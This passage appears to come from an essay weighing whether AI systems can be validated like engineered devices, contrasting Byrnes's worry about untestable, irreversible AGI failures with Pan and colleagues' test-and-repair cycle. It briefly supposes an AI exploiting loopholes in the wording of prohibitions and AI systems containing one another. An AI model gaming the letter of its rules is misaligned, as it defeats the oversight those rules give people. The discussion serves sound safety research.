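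According to Byrnes, those engineers knew exactly what a device should do in every situation that mattered, and what conditions it would face. They had a model that predicted the device's performance from its components. Their tests produced large amounts of data to compare with the model, so a mismatch could reveal something nobody had thought of.

He argues that this is impossible for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company. Such a company is valuable because nobody could have written down in advance what it should do. A list of prohibitions does not solve the problem either, because a clever system could find loopholes in the wording. If engineers knew how to make the system follow the spirit of the rules, they would not need a long list.

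Byrnes still calls the practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation, as the solar instrument did. He suspects that a specification for AGI would have to describe its motivation instead of its actions, and says he doesn't know how to write one.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. On both views, test evidence covers only the conditions of the test, and engineers should understand failures before giving a system more freedom. Byrnes also accepts that a system can be highly reliable in a specific situation, and compares it to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but fails in cold rain. A purchasing agent with a $500 limit works in conditions close to those of the indoor track, since a payment system can check the limit and the company can recover from a mistake.

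Byrnes disagrees with Pan and colleagues about whether engineers can keep learning from failures as AI systems take on open-ended work. Pan and colleagues rely on a cycle of testing, limited use, failure and repair. Byrnes expects AGI to reach situations that no safe test can reproduce, where the first serious failure could be irreversible. Gradual progress does not reassure him. He writes that if a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, testing one at a tenth of the yield and then at a fifth does not help.

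A commenter on his essay suggests that a data centre full of AI systems would provide redundancy, since a mostly well-behaved majority could contain the rest. The 90% overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured counts against this if the systems are copies of one model. The suggestion would be more plausible for systems whose failures had been shown to be largely separate.

Evaluators could narrow the disagreement by extending an agent's work in steps, for example from reordering stock to choosing suppliers and then to negotiating contracts, and publishing a forecast of its failures before each step. If the forecasts stayed accurate and the failures were of kinds already on the list, that would support Pan and colleagues. Frequent failures of unforeseen kinds would support Byrnes, as would a gap between tests and real use that widened as models improved.

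A better understanding of models' internals could also help justify extrapolating from tests. Byrnes wants a theory accurate enough to predict behaviour in untested conditions. Present measures fall well short of that. For instance, Lu and colleagues measured models' distance from the assistant persona and found that it correlated only moderately with harmful replies. A measure that predicted failure rates in new kinds of work, before anyone had observed them, would give engineers some of the basis for extrapolation that they have with metals. But even if it succeeded where failure is recoverable, Byrnes's main worry would remain, because that worry concerns cases where failure is not recoverable.
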